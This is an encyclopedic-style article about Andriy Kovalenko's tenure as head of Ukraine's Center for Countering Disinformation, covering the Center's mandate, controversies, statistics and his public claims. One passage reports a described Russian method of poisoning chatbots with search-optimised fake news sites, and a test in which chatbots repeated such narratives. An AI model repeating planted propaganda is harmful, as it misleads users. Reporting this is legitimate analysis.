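# Andriy Kovalenko, head of Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation from 2024 to 2026

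## The Center for Countering Disinformation: mandate, structure and record

Andriy Kovalenko is a Ukrainian journalist and communications specialist who headed the Center for Countering Disinformation from 26 January 2024 to 28 September 2026. He announced his resignation on Telegram, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy accepted it, according to Babel's *The head of the Center for Countering Disinformation Andriy Kovalenko is resigning*. Anait Khoperia became acting head on 1 October, as Бережная reported in *В ЦПД назначили временного руководителя* (2026).

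The Center (CCD in English, ЦПД in Ukrainian) is a small state body that tracks hostile messages about Ukraine, mostly Russian ones. It briefs officials on them and publishes warnings and rebuttals. It works under the National Security and Defense Council (the Council), which coordinates security policy under the president.

Ukrainian law does not define disinformation, although state strategies use the term freely. The Ukrainian parliament's study *Парламентське дослідження щодо правових механізмів протидії дезінформації в інформаційному просторі України* therefore uses the European Commission's 2018 definition: verifiably false or misleading information created and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. In 2020 the culture ministry drafted a bill with a definition and criminal penalties. Journalists and foreign partners objected, and the bill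 never reached parliament.

An information operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does, and it can use true statements as well as false ones. An information threat is the Center's unit for counting the hostile messages or campaigns it identifies. Ukraine's Information Security Strategy, which Zelenskyy approved in December 2021, applies the term to actual and potential phenomena, trends and factors in the information sphere that work against national interests. That wording could cover a single post or a campaign lasting months.

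### Founding

Zelenskyy announced plans for the Center on 9 March 2021 and hoped it would grow into an international hub against disinformation and propaganda, according to the President of Ukraine's *State and society must realize all information security threats* (2021). The Council formally decided to create it two days later. Such decisions take effect through a presidential decree, and Zelenskyy signed Decree 106/2021 on 19 March. He invoked Article 107 of the Constitution, which governs the Council, and the Council's secretary, Oleksiy Danilov, was assigned to monitor the decision's implementation, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Zelensky enacts NSDC decision to create Center for Countering Disinformation* (2021).

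Decree 137/2021 of 2 April 2021 appointed Polina Lysenko as the Center's first head. At its public launch on 6 April, she presented its work to ambassadors from the G7 countries and others. The President of Ukraine's *The Center for Countering Disinformation should become an international hub* (2021) reports that Andriy Yermak, then head of the president's office, told the diplomats the idea had been brewing since 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. Zelenskyy did not sign Decree 187/2021, which approved the regulation that still defines the Center's work, until 7 May.

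Lysenko's plans in April went beyond the mandate that followed. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *The work of the Center for Countering Disinformation has been presented* (2021), the Center was to establish a whole state policy against information threats, build a system of strategic communications and form a positive image of Ukraine abroad. Under the regulation, the Center helps develop strategic communications and submits policy proposals, but its tasks do not include Ukraine's image abroad.

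### Tasks, powers and limits

The Center's description of itself, dated 22 December 2021 and reproduced in *Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation website* (2024), lists eleven main tasks. Most are the work of a research and advisory office. Staff monitor the information space, identify present and likely threats, estimate their consequences and supply analysis to the Council and its chairman, the president. They propose how ministries should coordinate, what capacities the security services need and how the law should change. They also develop a method for recognising manipulative material, study other countries' experience, promote media literacy and help set priorities for foreign technical assistance.

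The Center has little power to compel anyone. According to *Про Центр протидії дезінформації* (2021), a summary of the decree by Ukraine's National Academy of Internal Affairs (НАВС), it may obtain statistics, reference material and other information, under the established procedure, from ministries, police and intelligence services, prosecutors, local authorities and companies under any form of ownership. The decree also made the Cabinet, rather than the Center, responsible for ensuring that ministries attend the Center's meetings, help to draft legal acts and share information. The Center has no punitive functions and cannot impose sanctions, but it can put a case to the Council, which has the power to impose them.

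The Center also makes requests to private companies. In 2023 it monitored YouTube continuously and asked the company to block channels that it judged to be a threat to national security and in breach of Ukrainian law. Бурдяк, Спесивцева and colleagues describe the practice in *Стратегія інформаційної безпеки 2021-2025 років* (2026), an assessment of the Information Security Strategy by the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation. They point out that the official report for that year doesn't give the criteria for a request, the share that YouTube granted, or how people whose material was blocked could defend their rights. The Center has no legal power over speech, but its requests can still affect what the public sees, and outsiders have little means of checking how it chooses which channels it asks YouTube to block.

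The president appoints and dismisses the head on the proposal of the Council's secretary, who also directs and coordinates the Center's activity. The same decree caps the staff at 52 (UNIAN, 2021). The Council budgeted 9.2477 million hryvnias for the Center's first year, about 340,000 US dollars at the exchange rate of the time (Рада національної безпеки і оборони України, 2021).

This chain of command drew criticism from the start. Centre UA (2021), a Ukrainian civic organisation, welcomed the attempt to coordinate state bodies but argued that the decree moved part of information policy from the culture ministry to the president and the Council. It also argued that the president had no constitutional authority to give the Cabinet such orders, and warned that a body under the president and outside parliamentary control could be used against the political opposition. It preferred to leave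 policy with the ministry, have an agency inside the ministry implement it, and have a separate body coordinate the police, the security service and others.

The Center's tasks are worded as advisory, which somewhat weakens the complaint about policy, since the Center submits proposals but does not decide on them. The wording does not address the complaint about oversight, because the president appoints and dismisses the head, and the president's own secretary of the Council supervises the work.

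### The other centre

In the same month, Ukraine set up a second body with an easily confused name, the Centre for Strategic Communications and Information Security. It began under the culture ministry, but its current statute, Держкомтелерадіо's *Статут державної установи «Центр стратегічних комунікацій та інформаційної безпеки»* (2026), places it under the State Committee for Television and Radio Broadcasting, which hires its head on contract. It mainly handles the government's own communication with the public. It prepares common messages so that state bodies speak with "one voice", runs information campaigns and promotes Ukraine's image abroad. Its best-known product is Spravdi, a project that debunks false stories in Ukrainian and English.

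Still, the two bodies' work overlaps considerably. Both analyse manipulative material, teach media literacy and work on an integrated system for assessing information threats, and both may request data from nearly the same list of institutions. They differ most clearly in whom they answer to, since Kovalenko's Center reported to the president's security council, while the Centre for Strategic Communications is part of the government.

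### How the work runs

Центр протидії дезінформації's *Пресконференція щодо підсумків роботи за 2023 рік Центру протидії дезінформації РНБО України*, a set of press conference slides on the year before Kovalenko arrived, describes how the Center handles hostile messages. The monitoring team enters each message in a database with the date, a description, the level of threat, the people or organisations involved and the narrative it serves. A Telegram bot sends new entries to the Center's staff and alerts senior officials to incidents that need special attention. For the most acute cases, the team fills in an "information response card" and sends it to the state body concerned, which decides what to do. Analysts look for campaigns behind the separate incidents and recommend responses. They write mainly for the security and defence sector, the president's office, the foreign ministry and foreign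 partners, and the Center adapts some of this material for the public.

The slides divide the Center's work into digital communications, monitoring and analysis, international cooperation, the recording of Russian information crimes, education and public communications. These fields may not match the formal departments. 2BS's *Kyrylo Viktorov*, a speaker's biography, names one department, the Department for Countering Information Threats to National Security. Viktorov joined the Center as an analyst after the full-scale invasion of 2022 and rose to head the department, which leads monitoring and analysis.

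The Center reaches the public through a website and accounts on Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Viber and YouTube. Its Viber account had 585,003 subscribers at the end of 2023. By 2025 the Center also had a project called the MordoRU Research Center and worked with bloggers in Europe and the United States. By then it was also running joint projects with Ukrainian partners, including the fact-checkers of VoxCheck and the investigative journalists of Bihus.info. In 2023 it gave 66 lectures in a programme for civil servants, and a training series it designed with parliament's education centre reached more than 800 children and teenagers.

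### Leadership before 2024 and the list of 2022

Lysenko came from the Prosecutor General's Office, where she had run the department for international legal cooperation and asset recovery. She led the Center in person for only a few months before going on maternity leave in August 2021, when her first deputy, Andriy Shapovalov, became acting head. Zelenskyy formally released her at her own request on 20 April 2023, according to the Ukrainian News Agency's *Zelenskyy Relieves Head Of Center For Countering Disinformation Lysenko*.

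The Center is best known abroad for a list of foreign public figures it published in July 2022, under Shapovalov, a year and a half before Kovalenko took over. The list was headed "Speakers who promote narratives consonant with Russian propaganda" and included the American journalist Glenn Greenwald, the political scientist John Mearsheimer, Senator Rand Paul, the former congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard and Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute in Washington.

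Greenwald called the list "McCarthyite idiocy", and several others on it rejected the accusation. The Quincy Institute, which argues for restraint in American foreign policy, said the list appeared to be an attempt to discredit and silence analysts who disagreed with Kyiv. Peter Goettler of the Cato Institute objected to having such a center at all. He argued that a government office that sorts truth from disinformation will be tempted to attack opinions the government dislikes, and he asked Kyiv to withdraw the accusations and apologise. The list disappeared from the Center's website, but on 3 October 2022 the Center posted an updated one under the same heading.

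The heading is the weak point. Disinformation requires a false or misleading statement and an intention to profit or deceive. A person can be "consonant" with Russian propaganda just by honestly holding an opinion that Moscow finds useful, such as that NATO's enlargement helped bring about the war. A government at war has good reason to track which foreign commentators Russian media amplify, but a state body needs evidence of deceit or coordination before it publishes their names, and a resemblance to Russian propaganda is not enough. The Center compelled nobody here, and publication alone caused the damage to reputations.

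### What the figures measure

The Center's most quoted figures date from May 2025, in Kovalenko's second year. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *To overcome the enemy's lies* (2025) reported that the Center had identified 21,335 information threats in just over four years, and Kovalenko put the total media reach of its materials at more than 1.7 billion. The Council also credited the Center with helping to block thousands of disinformation channels, disrupt hostile campaigns and expose agents of influence, but named none of them.

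The yearly counts are hard to reconcile with the four-year total. The Center recorded about 9,600 destructive messages in 2023. For 2024, the culture ministry's annual report, *Річний аналітичний звіт щодо реалізації Стратегії інформаційної безпеки за 2024 рік* (2025), lists more than 10,400 incidents, of which the Center processed 9,150. Together the two years account for some 20,000, which would leave about 1,300 threats for the remaining two years or so, including the first ten months of the full-scale invasion. "Messages", "incidents" and "information threats" are most likely different units, in which case the figures cannot be added together or used to identify a trend.

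Even a consistent count would be a poor measure of success. The number rises when Russia spreads more disinformation, when the Center buys better monitoring software, or when an analyst enters one campaign as ten incidents. Reach is a poor measure too. A total of 1.7 billion is about forty times Ukraine's pre-war population, so it must include the same people repeatedly, and someone who scrolls past a rebuttal may count as much as someone whose mind it changes. To show an effect, the Center would have to compare what people believed before and after they saw its material, or compare the beliefs of people who saw it with those of similar people who didn't.

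The culture ministry's report presents activity as achievement. The Center processed 87.98 per cent of logged incidents in 2024, and a table in the report gives the same figure as the rate at which "measures" were carried out. The table also lists an "effectiveness of response" of 84.63 per cent without giving a formula. The ministry cites surveys in which the share of people who knew how to recognise disinformation rose from 63.12 per cent in 2023 to 72.46 per cent in 2024. But more than forty national media-literacy campaigns ran in 2024, and the figures do not isolate the Center's contribution.

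The Center had the same problem separating cause from effect when it studied Russian soldiers. Its researchers found that the soldiers, including prisoners of war, quoted propaganda directly and elaborated on it in their own words, and concluded that propaganda gave them a motive to volunteer. But the finding is equally consistent with soldiers enlisting for money and adopting the justification afterwards.

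Outside assessments focus more on the whole Ukrainian system than on the Center. According to the 2024 Disinformation Resilience Index, cited in the parliamentary study, Ukraine was the most resilient of ten Central and Eastern European countries and had seen significant legal and institutional changes, but its state policy was still incoherent. Бурдяк and colleagues examined the official reports for 2023 to 2025 and found similar problems with coordination. The Strategy had given the Council the coordinating role, with the Center's help, but left unclear how the Council, the Cabinet, the ministries and the two centres were to work together day to day. The reports relied mostly on the responsible bodies' own accounts, with no systematic independent check, and many of the indicators measured the volume of work.

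Part of their evidence comes from two meetings, one with 20 experts and the other with 15, which they organised jointly with the Centre for Strategic Communications. The Centre is a state body with a stake in the findings, though the ministry's own reports describe the same gaps in coordination. The experts said some arrangements had produced results, especially in defence and international communications. They also observed that cooperation between state bodies depended heavily on the professional contacts and personal initiative of particular officials, and that much of it had never become established procedure.

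## Kovalenko's career, appointment and resignation

Kovalenko worked for news websites and in government communications before joining the Center. Published accounts of his earlier career are short and share much of their wording. They probably derive from a single biography, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

### Journalism and communications

Kovalenko graduated in sociology from Taras Shevchenko University of Kyiv in 2012, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Zelenskyy appoints Kovalenko head of Center for Countering Disinformation at NSDC*. The agency says he began working as a journalist at the end of 2010, while still a student. Бабич (2026), in *Андрій Коваленко йде з посади керівника ЦПД РНБО* for the television channel 24 Kanal, says Kovalenko's career began in 2012 at the newspaper Segodnya. The agency does not name his employer in 2010, so he may have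 joined Segodnya earlier than Бабич states or worked somewhere else first.

In 2013 he worked at the publication Kommentarii. At the end of that year, around the time the Maidan protests began in Kyiv, he became editor of the Espreso television channel's website. He moved to the news site Depo.ua in 2015 and stayed for about five years, his longest job in Бабич's chronology. He started as an editor, rose to first deputy editor-in-chief, and ran the newsroom in 2019 and 2020.

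Both accounts also call him a public relations consultant, which fits his later jobs, and a specialist in information technology. There is little support for the latter beyond his appearances, from 2018, as an information technology expert at forums held by a Polish institute of East European studies. Бережная also mentions these appearances, but nobody reports what he spoke about. His degree was in sociology and none of his listed jobs was technical, so his expertise was more likely in online media than in engineering.

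He left journalism in 2020. From May of that year he worked in communications at the State Agency of Fisheries and the State Inspectorate of Urban Planning, though the accounts give no separate dates for the two jobs. He also ran media work at a local election headquarters of Servant of the People, Zelenskyy's party, in the Borshchahivka community just outside Kyiv. This may have been for the nationwide local elections of October 2020, which would fit the sequence, but the accounts don't date the campaign.

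Kovalenko's campaign job is somewhat relevant to Centre UA's 2021 warning about political misuse of the Center, because Zelenskyy later put a man who had worked for his party in charge of it. But the job was a minor one in a local campaign, and it is not evidence that Kovalenko used the Center against the opposition or that he got the post because of his party work.

### Military rank

Kovalenko held the rank of lieutenant, but little else about his military service is on the public record. Бережная and Бабич both place him in the Armed Forces. 24 Kanal's profile uses the broader term "Defence Forces", which also covers bodies such as the National Guard. None of them reports when he joined, which unit he served in, what he did there or whether he saw combat.

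Kovalenko's rank of lieutenant, a junior officer's rank, does not establish how he became an officer, because Ukraine has commissioned officers through both military academies and reserve training at civilian universities. He held civilian jobs almost continuously from 2012 until at least 2020, which rules out a conventional military career. Published accounts do not cover the period between the communications work he began in 2020 and his arrival at the Center, which includes the first year of the full-scale invasion. He may well have joined the forces then, as many Ukrainian civilians did, but no published source confirms it.

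### Deputy head, then head

Kovalenko was already a deputy head of the Center when Zelenskyy promoted him, the Ukrainian News Agency reported at the time. The agency did not say when he had started. The best evidence is his farewell message of September 2026, in which he wrote of "three years" at the Center.

Kovalenko was head for two years and eight months, so the rest of the three years must be his time as deputy. If the figure is exact, he arrived in late September 2023 and was deputy for about four months. He may have been rounding, though, and could have arrived at any time from the spring of 2023 to January 2024. Some of the coverage did not separate his time as deputy from his time as head. Бабич, for example, wrote that Kovalenko was leaving the post of head after three years' work.

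By January 2024, the Center had been without a permanent head for nine months. Kovalenko took over from the acting head, Andriy Shapovalov. Babel describes Kovalenko as Lysenko's replacement, which is correct in that Lysenko was the last permanent head.

Censor.NET's *Andrii Kovalenko becomes new head of Center for Countering Disinformation* reports that before the appointment, Zelenskyy issued a decree allowing military personnel to head the Center, but gives neither the decree's number nor its date. Wartime law permits officers to leave the forces only on limited grounds. The decree let an officer run the Center while still serving, but did not reserve the post for officers.

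The order of events suggests that Zelenskyy changed the rule with Kovalenko in mind. If so, the change is the best available evidence that Kovalenko was a serving officer in early 2024 and not just a reservist with a rank. However, the report does not link the rule to him by name, and the change would have applied to any other officer too.

Zelenskyy signed the appointment, Decree 29/2024, on 26 January. UNN's *Kovalenko will head the Center for Countering Disinformation. Zelensky signs a decree* (2024) quotes its text as a single sentence, which names Andriy Valeriyovych Kovalenko as head without explaining the choice. He had spent most of his working life editing news for the web, which suited the Center's task of presenting its findings to a mass audience through social media. In the same month he became a co-host of "About the War", a project of the Center and the state news agency Ukrinform.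 The published accounts show no comparable experience in the Center's other main task, intelligence-style analysis for the security services, before he became deputy head.

### Resignation

On 17 September 2026, eleven days before Kovalenko's departure became official, Detector Media, a Ukrainian publication that covers the media, reported from unnamed sources that he was leaving because he wanted to change the direction of his work. According to Бережная's account of that report, the sources said he would stay in the security sector and take charge of a "cognitive and analytical sphere", but did not name the institution. The search for a successor still seemed to be under way, and Detector Media was waiting for the Center to confirm or deny the story.

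Babel cites another version from the same day, in which Kovalenko had asked his superiors to transfer him to a different security post. Both versions could be true, but only a transfer implies that a new job was waiting for him.

Zelenskyy removed him from the post on 28 September by Decree 971/2026. He gave no reason in the line UNN quotes. Kovalenko thanked Zelenskyy on Telegram for accepting his application to resign. Some headlines said that the president had "dismissed" Kovalenko and others that Kovalenko had resigned. Both are accurate, because the Ukrainian verb *звільнити* covers firing an official as well as releasing one who has asked to go.

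In the message he credited his team with building a strong institution, producing more media material to counter disinformation and shape "the Ukrainian agenda", and working much more closely with international partners. He gave no figures. Shaping the agenda means promoting Ukraine's own themes as well as answering Russia's, which is closer to the work of the Centre for Strategic Communications than to most of the Center's formal tasks.

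Kovalenko explained his resignation by writing only that it was time to move on and that he was glad of it. Бережная reported that he said he would remain in national security and in the "cognitive confrontation" with Russia, his term for the contest over how people perceive and judge events. This is wider than disinformation, since true information can also change a person's judgement. He would also continue his personal media pages, and be more active on them than while in office, according to Шподарева (2026), in *Коваленко залишає посаду керівника ЦПД РНБО*.

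The stated reason for Kovalenko's resignation is plausible but has no independent confirmation. It comes from him and from anonymous sources who may have been close to him. The anonymous sources were right that he was leaving, which makes their claim about his next job somewhat more credible.

Kovalenko left during a period of wide turnover in Ukraine's security leadership. РБК-Україна noted in its report on him that Zelenskyy had dismissed the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and the chief of the General Staff, Andriy Hnatov, in July. By late September, Kovalenko also had a new superior, Ihor Klymenko, the Council's new secretary, and Rustem Umerov had gone to head the foreign intelligence service. None of the reports connects Kovalenko's resignation with Klymenko's arrival or indicates a dispute between them.

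Чиренко (2026), in *Центр протидії дезинформації залишився без керівника*, mistakenly called him Oleksandr Kovalenko, the name of a military commentator who never headed the Center.

As of the latest reports, dated 1 October 2026, no new post for Kovalenko was publicly known. His military status was also unclear, because the decree removed him from his civilian post at the Center, and such a removal does not by itself discharge an officer from the forces.

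### Anait Khoperia

The Center went three days without a named head. On 1 October, the Council announced that Anait Khoperia, one of the Center's managers, had become acting head (*Анаїт Хоперія призначена виконувачкою обов'язків керівника Центру протидії дезінформації*, 2026). The Council's biography of her is more detailed and more clearly dated than anything published about Kovalenko.

Khoperia is a lawyer. She earned a master's degree with honours in 2015 from Taras Shevchenko University, which Kovalenko also attended, and a candidate of legal sciences degree, roughly a doctorate, in 2023. Her first job, in 2015 and 2016, was as assistant to an international expert at the National Anti-Corruption Bureau, with support from the British embassy. She later worked on international disputes at the justice ministry, in the legal department of the State Tax Service and on international cooperation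 at Ukrzaliznytsia, the state railway. She has also taken part in the US State Department's International Visitor Leadership Program, an exchange for foreign professionals.

She joined the Center in June 2021, two months after its public launch and, by Kovalenko's own count, about two years before he did. She began as a manager for international cooperation and rose to deputy head. She also led the Department for Countering Information Threats to National Security, the analytical department that Kyrylo Viktorov has also headed. The Council does not say when she led it, so it is unclear whether she or Viktorov did so first.

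She was an insider with experience of the Center's analysis and foreign contacts, whereas Zelenskyy's previous choice was a former editor who had worked there for perhaps a few months. The Council said she would continue the work against information threats and announced no change of policy. It gave no date for choosing a permanent head, and Zelenskyy had not named one by 1 October. An acting head can stay in the post for a long time, as Shapovalov did for more than two years.

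## Kovalenko as a public voice on the information war

Kovalenko usually made his statements in short posts on his personal Telegram channel, akovalenko1989, and Ukrainian news sites reported them within hours. He also spoke on the telethon, the joint news broadcast that Ukraine's main television channels began in 2022, and wrote a column for the business site LIGA.net.

Kovalenko posted a great deal on Telegram. A post from 4 December 2025 that prm.ua linked to is numbered 10139, and Telegram numbers a channel's messages in order. This is only a rough guide to how much he posted as head of the center, because the numbering includes deleted messages and he may have opened the channel before he took the job.

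Journalists often failed to distinguish Kovalenko from the institution he led. prm.ua credited that post to the Center, though the link led to his personal channel. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Andrii Kovalenko*, a page that collects the site's stories about him, includes headlines that begin "Ukraine says", "Ukraine warns" and "Kyiv". Readers could therefore mistake one official's opinion for the position of the state. The page lists twenty stories from August 2025 to April 2026, and only two of the headlines plainly describe an information operation. Most of the others concern air strikes, missiles, the front line or the peace talks.

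Figures for his audience are incomplete. UNN's *There are no threats to the Kyiv HPP dam*, one of many stories based on the same 2024 post, had 50,728 views. The twelve stories that 24 Kanal tagged with his name between 13 May and 20 June 2026 each had between 311 and 8,846 views. Neither site's count includes his Telegram readers, and his reach probably came mostly from the number of outlets that ran the same post.

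Telegram was an awkward platform for countering disinformation. Ukrinform's *Russia's main influence campaigns run via Telegram, TikTok, Viber* reports that the strategic communications expert Liubov Tsybulska named it among the main channels for Russian influence and called for restrictions on it. But many Ukrainians also got their news there, so a rebuttal posted elsewhere would have missed many of the people who had seen the rumour.

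### The Kyiv dam

On 26 August 2024 Russia launched its largest air attack since the start of the full-scale invasion. Russian Telegram channels circulated a video that appeared to show a strike on the Kyiv hydroelectric plant in Vyshhorod, just upstream of the capital. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Key facts about Kyiv Hydroelectric Power Plant* (2024), the regional administration acknowledged damage to two energy facilities but did not name them. The rumour of a strike on the plant was frightening because the collapse of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 had flooded a large part of the Kherson region.

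Kovalenko answered that afternoon, writing that the Kyiv hydroelectric dam faced no threat and that missiles could not destroy it. He rejected the comparison with Kakhovka, saying the explosion there had come from inside. He said the Russians were using the subject "to stir up panic, no more", as translated in Interfax-Ukraine's *Disinformation Countering Center denies threat to Kyiv HPP dam* (2024).

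Kovalenko was right that the dam was not in danger of breaching. Two days later Ihor Syrota, the director of the state-owned operator Ukrhydroenergo, said that it would not breach, according to Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv dam not in danger of breaching after Russian attack, company says* (2024). But Syrota added that the company could not yet assess all the technical consequences, as Ukrainska Pravda's *No threat of Kyiv dam breach or flooding* (2024) reports. He was describing the effects of one attack, whereas Kovalenko had claimed, without citing an engineering assessment, that missiles could not destroy the dam at all.

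His post also didn't say whether missiles had hit the plant, which they had. Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia strikes at Kyiv hydroelectric power station* (2024) took the post as confirmation of the strike, but the words it quotes don't confirm it and could just as easily be read as a denial. The Russian channels were using a real event to alarm people, and a clearer rebuttal would have confirmed the hit before dismissing the danger of a flood.

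### Mobilisation, peace talks and legitimacy

In a post on 25 February 2025, Kovalenko wrote that Russian messaging still focused mainly on mobilisation, peace and war, according to Ukrainian News' *Russia seeks to disrupt any peace process* (2025). He said Russia's "key task" was to "sow informational divisions" alongside its attacks at the front and from the air. The quoted passages include no specific channel, video or false statement as an example.

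On 1 April he said that Russian operations inside Ukraine mainly tried to discredit mobilisation and set civilians against soldiers. In the West, he said, they portrayed the Ukrainian government as unwilling to make peace and as undermining a ceasefire, to make it look illegitimate. Shostal (2025), in *Civilian Against Military. NSDC Expert Named Main 'Fake' About Ukraine*, also reports that he described Kremlin messages about a rift between the United States and Europe and about neo-Nazis in Kyiv.

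Independent research supports his account of the themes. The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, analysed more than 580,000 comments for *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024). It found coordinated accounts pushing anti-Ukrainian messages in both Russian and Ukrainian. The Kyiv Independent examined a fake video in which a crying conscript gives his age as 23, although Ukraine's minimum age for mobilisation is 25.

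Russian officials themselves made the legitimacy argument. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research institute in Washington, recorded one instance in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 10, 2025* (2025). The Russian diplomat Rodion Miroshnik suggested that Zelenskyy was no longer a lawful president because Ukraine did not hold an election in 2024. Ukrainian law forbids elections under martial law.

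Kovalenko's claims about effect are weaker. He said Ukrainian countermeasures were keeping the Russian operations from getting the results Moscow wanted, but he offered no measurement. He named an exception, the spread of stories about failings in what were apparently the army's recruitment offices (the English version of Shostal's article garbles the name), and called for reform of those offices.

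If the offices needed reform, some of the complaints were presumably true. Rebuttal works against invented stories, but a real grievance that Russian accounts amplify will persist until somebody fixes its cause. Kovalenko seems to have recognised this, and his remark is a rare concession of a point inconvenient to his own side.

Kovalenko argued that Russia was also trying to divide Ukraine from its allies. In about July 2026 he warned that Russia might attack the Baltic states with drones disguised as Ukrainian ones, and stage provocations against Poland, to destroy the allies' trust in Kyiv. Romanchenko reports in *The Centre for Public Diplomacy has stated that Russia is preparing provocations* that Kovalenko named Russian military intelligence as the organiser, but reports no evidence for the warning. Such warnings are hard to assess afterwards, because if no attack follows, the warning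 may have been wrong or may have deterred Russia.

### The rumoured offensive on Chernihiv

In early December 2025, while American envoys were discussing a peace plan with Moscow, claims spread that Russia was preparing an offensive on Chernihiv, a regional capital in northern Ukraine. Some Ukrainian Telegram channels repeated the claims, prm.ua reported.

Kovalenko responded on 4 December that such campaigns were meant to put "additional psychological pressure on Ukrainian society" and to make the Russian army look able to "win everywhere on the front", Espreso reported. He added that Russia lacked the forces to attack the city, that Ukrainian troops controlled the region, and that Russia had run similar campaigns about Sumy and Kharkiv.

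Other assessments supported his military judgement that month. Ukraine's General Staff also considered a large offensive in the region unlikely in the short term, as Censor.NET reported in *Russian Federation does not have capacity to launch large-scale offensive on Chernihiv* (2025). The General Staff is on the same side as Kovalenko, but ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 21, 2025* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Russian forces had by then made limited cross-border attacks in the Sumy and Kharkiv regions, but had not prepared a new offensive across Ukraine's northern border.

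There is much less evidence that an organised campaign was under way. On the day of Kovalenko's post, ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 4, 2025* (2025) relied mainly on him in concluding that Russia "appears to have launched a new cognitive warfare campaign" about Chernihiv. ISW itself had found only "a limited number" of Russian military bloggers "vaguely implying" that an attack was coming. It thought the Kremlin might amplify the story later.

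The next morning, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia pushes false narrative of looming attack on Chernihiv* (2025) reported ISW's assessment. The story mentioned Kovalenko, but the headline credited only ISW. Within a day, Ukrainian readers were seeing his assessment again, now attributed to an American institute, and anyone who saw both versions might have counted two sources when there was little more than one.

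### Artificial intelligence

Kovalenko made his two most detailed statements on AI in 2025. In about May, he described a Russian method of "poisoning" large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He said operators mass-produced fake news sites and sham analysis and optimized the pages for search engines, making chatbots more likely to pick up and repeat the content. He also said algorithms were searching millions of posts for signs of anxiety, fatigue or frustration so that operators could target the people who wrote them with false stories. Odessa Journal's *How AI is shaping modern warfare and information battles* (2025) and UNN's *Russia is "poisoning" AI language models with fakes about Ukraine* (2025) carry versions of the statement.

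A test from two months earlier supports part of this. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of about 150 websites. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the narratives in 33 per cent of cases. The figure is for questions built around known falsehoods, not for ordinary use, and newer models have since replaced those chatbots. The test also doesn't prove that poisoning was the cause, since a chatbot may repeat a planted story just because few other pages cover the subject. Neither version of Kovalenko's statement gives an example of a Russian operation that used the emotional mapping he described.

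In December he told the telethon that Russia was developing AI tools, probably with Chinese support. He said it was using AI to make more realistic deepfakes (fabricated or altered video, images or audio of people), most of which targeted the Ukrainian army and simulated discontent or crises among soldiers. He added that AI made it cheaper to expand bot farms, which are networks of fake accounts run by software. He expected the problem to get worse, though he thought TikTok had improved somewhat since it began filtering content by keyword.

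There was good evidence of fake army videos. A month earlier, clips of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering in large numbers near Pokrovsk had spread across several platforms. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found an AI video generator's watermark on them. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) reports that the news agency AFP counted dozens of videos of soldiers surrendering or weeping, with millions of views in total.

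His most striking number has much less support. He said that Russian bot farms wrote more than 67 per cent of the comments under Ukrainian Telegram channels with over a million subscribers, and that the share had doubled in a year. Komersant Ukrainian's *The war on Telegram* (2025) gives no method for the estimate. The headline also exaggerated his claim by describing the comments as "generated by AI" and applying the figure to the whole Ukrainian segment, when he had described only comments by bot farms under the largest channels.

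DFRLab and the research company OpenMinds had identified 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments on channels aimed at the occupied territories, according to DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025). This confirms that such networks exist on a large scale, but it counts accounts on different channels, so it cannot confirm the 67 per cent figure, which is a share of comments. To support that figure, the Center would have to publish its sample of comments, its test for identifying bots and how often that test mistakes a real person for a bot.

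Other figures on AI from this period come from the Center's unsigned posts, not from Kovalenko. In one post, the Center counted 191 Russian operations with AI-generated content since the start of 2025, with at least 84.5 million views, according to Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare*. The warning about the Pokrovsk videos, reported in UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering'*, also came from the Center.

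Kovalenko described the threat at much greater length than any remedy. The main countermeasure in his May statement was the Center's existing use of machine learning to look for synchronised bots and artificially boosted Telegram channels. In his undated column *Artificial intelligence and the information war of the future*, he urged readers to look beyond the war with Russia and pointed to China, where the government makes AI companies build censorship into their models.

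### Missiles, oil and the Chonhar bridge

Kovalenko also made claims about the war that had little to do with disinformation. On 31 March 2026 he said that Ukrainian strikes had cut Russia's monthly missile production by nearly 40 per cent and its oil exports by about 45 per cent. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine knocked out up to 40% of Russian missiles* (2026) gives no source for either figure, but it cites satellite images of large fires at the Baltic oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga. It also reports his statement that Ukraine had hit at least five chemical plants in a month.

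Kovalenko's missile claim was about monthly production, but RBC-Ukraine's headline referred to missiles in general, as did *Ukraine Eliminated Up To 40% Of Russian Missiles And Collapsed Oil Exports* (2026), from the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97. Losing part of a month's output is far less serious than losing the same share of an arsenal. Outsiders can do little to check even the original figure because Russia keeps its missile production secret.

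Oil exports are easier to check. Russian exports of crude and oil products rose by 320,000 barrels a day in March, to 7.1 million, according to International Energy Agency findings reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russia hit a record oil revenue month* (2026). A 45 per cent loss from February's level would have left about 3.7 million. Export revenue almost doubled, to 19 billion dollars, because the war in Iran had pushed up the price of oil.

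The attacks on the ports were heaviest at the end of March, so a monthly average might not show a collapse in the last few days. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, judged on 1 April that the attacks were paralysing a significant share of Russia's export capacity. It estimated that the Baltic ports handled about a third of Russia's crude exports and nearly half of its oil product exports. Stopping every shipment from those ports would therefore have cut Russia's oil exports by between a third and a half, and Kovalenko's figure of 45 per cent is near the top of that range.

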